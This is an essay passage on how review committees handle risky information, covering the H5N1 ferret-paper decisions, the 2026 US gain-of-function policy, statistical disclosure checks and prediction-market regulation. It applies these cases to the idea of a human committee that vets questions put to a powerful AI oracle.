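Committees have more experience deciding whether to release dangerous scientific findings. In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

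In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details of two studies that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, only selected scientists would have received the full information. There was no system for sharing it this way, and Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, had already described his work at a conference in Malta that September.

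The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers and added data. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after some scientific clarifications. If the board had required nine-tenths approval, it would have blocked Fouchier's paper.

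The majority thought the findings would not help anyone misuse the virus in the near term, and might help health officials recognise dangerous strains in birds and people. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating with the United States if it held back information useful for public health. The minority thought that the surveillance systems of the time were too poor to make much use of the findings soon, and that attention to laboratory-made mutations might distract from natural ones.

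The two sides disagreed partly about what matters, but also about a fact. The majority read Fouchier's revised paper as describing viruses that did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority concluded from the same paper that the viruses that spread through the air seemed to be as dangerous as the original strain. All 18 voting members had the paper, had questioned the scientists who wrote it, and had heard from flu and security experts.

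Accounts differ on why the board changed its mind. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka credits a better understanding of what the work meant for public health. In a letter that leaked to the press, board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies and also ran the board's office, so his complaint was at least plausible. The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

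Nobody is known to have used the papers to make a weapon, but this is weak evidence of who was right. If publication had created a 1% risk of misuse each year, there would still have been an 87% chance of no misuse in fourteen years.

The board concluded that governments should deal with such problems early in the research, before a manuscript exists, which amounts to screening the question. Screening would have been hard in this case because, until the experiments succeeded, scientists weren't sure that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

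### Rules for risky biology since 2024

The US government issued a new policy a day before the board's reversal. It required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous germs and toxins, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. In 2024 the government replaced this and related policies with a broader one, which was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, the White House issued an executive order calling for another policy within a few months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one.

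The replacement came out on 28 July 2026 and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that gives a biological agent more dangerous properties. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the ban covers work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain listed outcomes. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated germs, while the new one starts from the possible consequences, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

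Starting from consequences makes sense, because an experiment can turn a germ that isn't on any list into a dangerous one. But it is harder for reviewers, because two careful people may disagree about whether a proposal has a "substantial risk" of producing something dangerous, while anyone can check whether it mentions H5N1. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), is more optimistic and calls the new policy a single, clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

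Under the policy, researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies must each attest that a project isn't of a prohibited kind before it goes ahead. The policy also gave the government 90 days to set up one independent body to review risky projects and 120 days to publish guidance. Both deadlines fell before the end of November. NIH had already told scientists in 2025 to stop work that might fall under the ban. It said flagged projects would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place, so some scientists have waited over a year to learn whether they may continue. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports experts' concern that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for outbreaks.

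The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research barely addresses AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

### Checking statistics before release

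Reviewers of statistics have an easier job and work faster. Many statistical offices let approved researchers analyse confidential records on a secure computer. The researchers may ask nearly any question, but they can't take any results away until a member of staff has checked them.

Guidelines that European statistical offices drew up around 2010 give the checkers simple rules of thumb. Each cell of a table should describe at least ten people or firms, and no single firm should account for more than half of a cell's total. The guidelines also treat types of statistics differently. A checker releases the results of a regression (an estimate of how one quantity varies with others) unless there is a particular reason not to, but withholds a table of counts until the researcher has shown that it is harmless. Checkers can often apply such rules without being experts on the subject, and researchers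 can learn them and prepare their results accordingly.

Minimum group sizes don't stop the trackers that Denning and her colleagues described, so a checker also has to compare each table with the ones already released. This is difficult even for specialists. The US Census Bureau has had a Disclosure Review Board since the 1990s, but the bureau still published the 2010 tables from which its own researchers later reconstructed people's records.

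Reviewers could check an oracle's answers in a similar way before release. But unlike a statistical office, someone reviewing a reactor design would have no list of secrets to look for.

### A market in questions about the Middle East

Forecasting questions have had reviewers too, including angry senators in one famous case. From 2001 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded work on prediction markets, whose prices serve as forecasts. Science News' *Best Guess* describes one of the projects, the Policy Analysis Market, as a market on Middle East events such as Syria's future economic output and the political instability of Iran. The project's website also invited participants to suggest topics, and listed terrorist attacks and assassinations as topics they might suggest.

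On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the Pentagon's planned prediction market. The Washington Times (2003) listed a North Korean missile attack and the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat among the events that traders could profit from predicting. According to CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003), Senator Carl Levin said he first thought the plan was a hoax. The Pentagon cancelled the market on 29 July, about two months before trading was due to begin.

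The senators reasonably objected to some of the questions, because a person who has bet on an assassination gains if it happens and might help it along. But a bettor could not easily profit by damaging the Syrian economy, and the cancellation removed harmless questions about the economy along with the dangerous ones. It also prevented anyone from learning whether the market would have forecast well. A committee that reviewed the questions one at a time could have kept most of them.

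That objection applies less to an oracle that forecasts an assassination, because the oracle pays nobody. But an assassin could use its answer to choose the month with the best chance of success.

### Bets on war and death in 2026

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) now faces the same issue on a much larger scale. It oversees exchanges that list "event contracts", which typically pay a dollar if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) records what happens to case-by-case approval when the number of cases grows.

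Until 2000, an exchange had to get the CFTC's approval for each new contract and show that trading in it would not be "contrary to the public interest". Congress then let exchanges certify their own contracts. Between 2006 and 2020 they listed an average of five new event contracts a year. In 2025 they listed about 1,600.

In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC power to block event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity, if it decides they are against the public interest. The CFTC's 2011 rule seems to ban all such contracts, but in practice the agency went on judging them individually, and did so rarely. Its reviews have mostly concerned elections and sport, and it has twice ruled against election contracts. In the more recent case, the exchange Kalshi wanted to list contracts on which party would control Congress. The CFTC argued that these involved gaming,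 because betting on an election is a form of gambling. In 2024 a court disagreed and held that "involve" refers to the event people bet on, which here was an election.

Under new leadership, the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 and withdrew a proposal for outright bans in February 2026. In June it proposed to keep judging contracts case by case, although those on terrorism, assassination and war would be "highly likely" to fail review. The agency argues in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that event contracts are also a source of useful information. A lack of clear and objective settlement criteria would count against a contract, which would give exchanges a reason to write well-posed questions.

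The CFTC's prediction market rule reached the White House for review in November. Jarvis (2026), in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*, describes it as a final rule, but the filing quoted in The Block's *CFTC prediction market rules advance to White House review* (2026) still refers to proposing rules. The plan had received more than 1,300 comments, and 44 state attorneys general opposed it. Most of the dispute is about sport, which the states want to regulate as gambling.

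Some in Congress want to give the CFTC less discretion. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote. It would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations and individual deaths. The ban would extend to contracts whose outcome is reasonably expected to depend mainly on someone's death, even if the wording doesn't mention it (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The bill needs the House's approval and the president's signature to become law.

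That clause addresses a weakness of judging questions by their wording. Kalshi had a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. He was in his eighties and held the post for life, so death was a likely way for him to leave it. After he was killed, Kalshi refused to pay the people who had bet on his departure, because its rules excluded death. Applying the clause also requires somebody to forecast how an event is likely to come about before deciding whether people may bet on it.

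Questions about war can leak secrets as well. One trader made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him in January. If the trader knew about the operation, his bets revealed some of that knowledge to anyone watching the price. An oracle that had read secret documents could leak them through its forecasts in the same way.

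### How often reviewers agree

All these bodies rely on people to judge proposals or findings, and researchers have tested how consistently people do that. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described asking ethics boards to approve the same low-risk study at 43 American veterans' clinics.

| Decision | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Exempted it from review | 1 |
| Gave it a quicker, expedited review | 10 |
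| Required a full review | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the paperwork used about 4,680 hours of staff time. A researcher who went to only one board could not have known whether it was unusually strict.

Panels that judge quality do little better. The organisers of a large machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, sent 166 of the 2014 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

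Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 experts review 25 applications for NIH research grants. On average, two experts' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the experts were trying to rank good proposals, which is harder than telling good from bad. Reviewers would surely agree more about questions that are clearly dangerous, such as how to make nerve gas, or clearly harmless. But an oracle's committee would spend most of its time on the cases in between, and the evidence suggests that its decisions on those would often depend on which members reviewed them.

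Disagreement between reviewers can also be useful. If they work separately, an owner could release an answer only when several of them approve, and look more closely when they disagree. This takes longer and causes more false refusals.

### What a committee for an oracle would need

If an oracle gets 1,000 questions a day and a committee of 20 spends ten minutes on each, one committee can handle 48 questions in an eight-hour day. The oracle would need 21 committees, or about 420 people. Ten minutes is also very little compared with the two days the NSABB spent on two papers, after months of preparation. A committee is therefore realistic only for an oracle that people consult a few times a week, or for the few questions that a faster screen has picked out.

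The committee's members would have to understand the answers. To judge the garage generator, they would have needed an expert on bombs as well as one on reactors, and they would have had to know that beforehand. Experts in a dangerous subject also tend to work for the people who want the answers. Most of those who understood the ferret experiments were flu researchers, whose own work depended on being able to do and publish similar ones.

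Independence from the owner might mean that members have their own budget and fixed terms, and that the owner can't choose the agenda. An independent body can still come under political control. The CFTC doesn't own the exchanges it regulates, but it reversed its view of election contracts when its leadership changed.

The committee would also have to see the answer before the asker does, for the same reason that statistical offices check results as well as requests. Reading it would expose members to any slant in the answer and teach them any dangerous designs it contained. An owner could reduce the risk by having separate groups read separate parts, but only someone who had read the whole answer might be able to spot the part that turns a generator into a bomb.

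Secrecy conflicts with the 2012 idea of publishing the questions. The NSABB compromised by meeting in private and hearing a classified briefing, then publishing its votes and the reasons on both sides. A committee for an oracle could do the same, though sometimes even disclosing that it had blocked an answer would be a hint.

No government or company appears to have set up a body that approves individual questions to a powerful AI. Where the US government helps Anthropic vet customers, it approves organisations, which can then ask anything the company's rules allow. The review body in the 2026 biology policy reviews research projects. The CFTC's rules and the Senate's bill apply to exchanges and the clearing houses that settle their trades. Even if both take effect, someone barred from betting on whether a president will be killed by June could still ask an AI forecaster for the odds.
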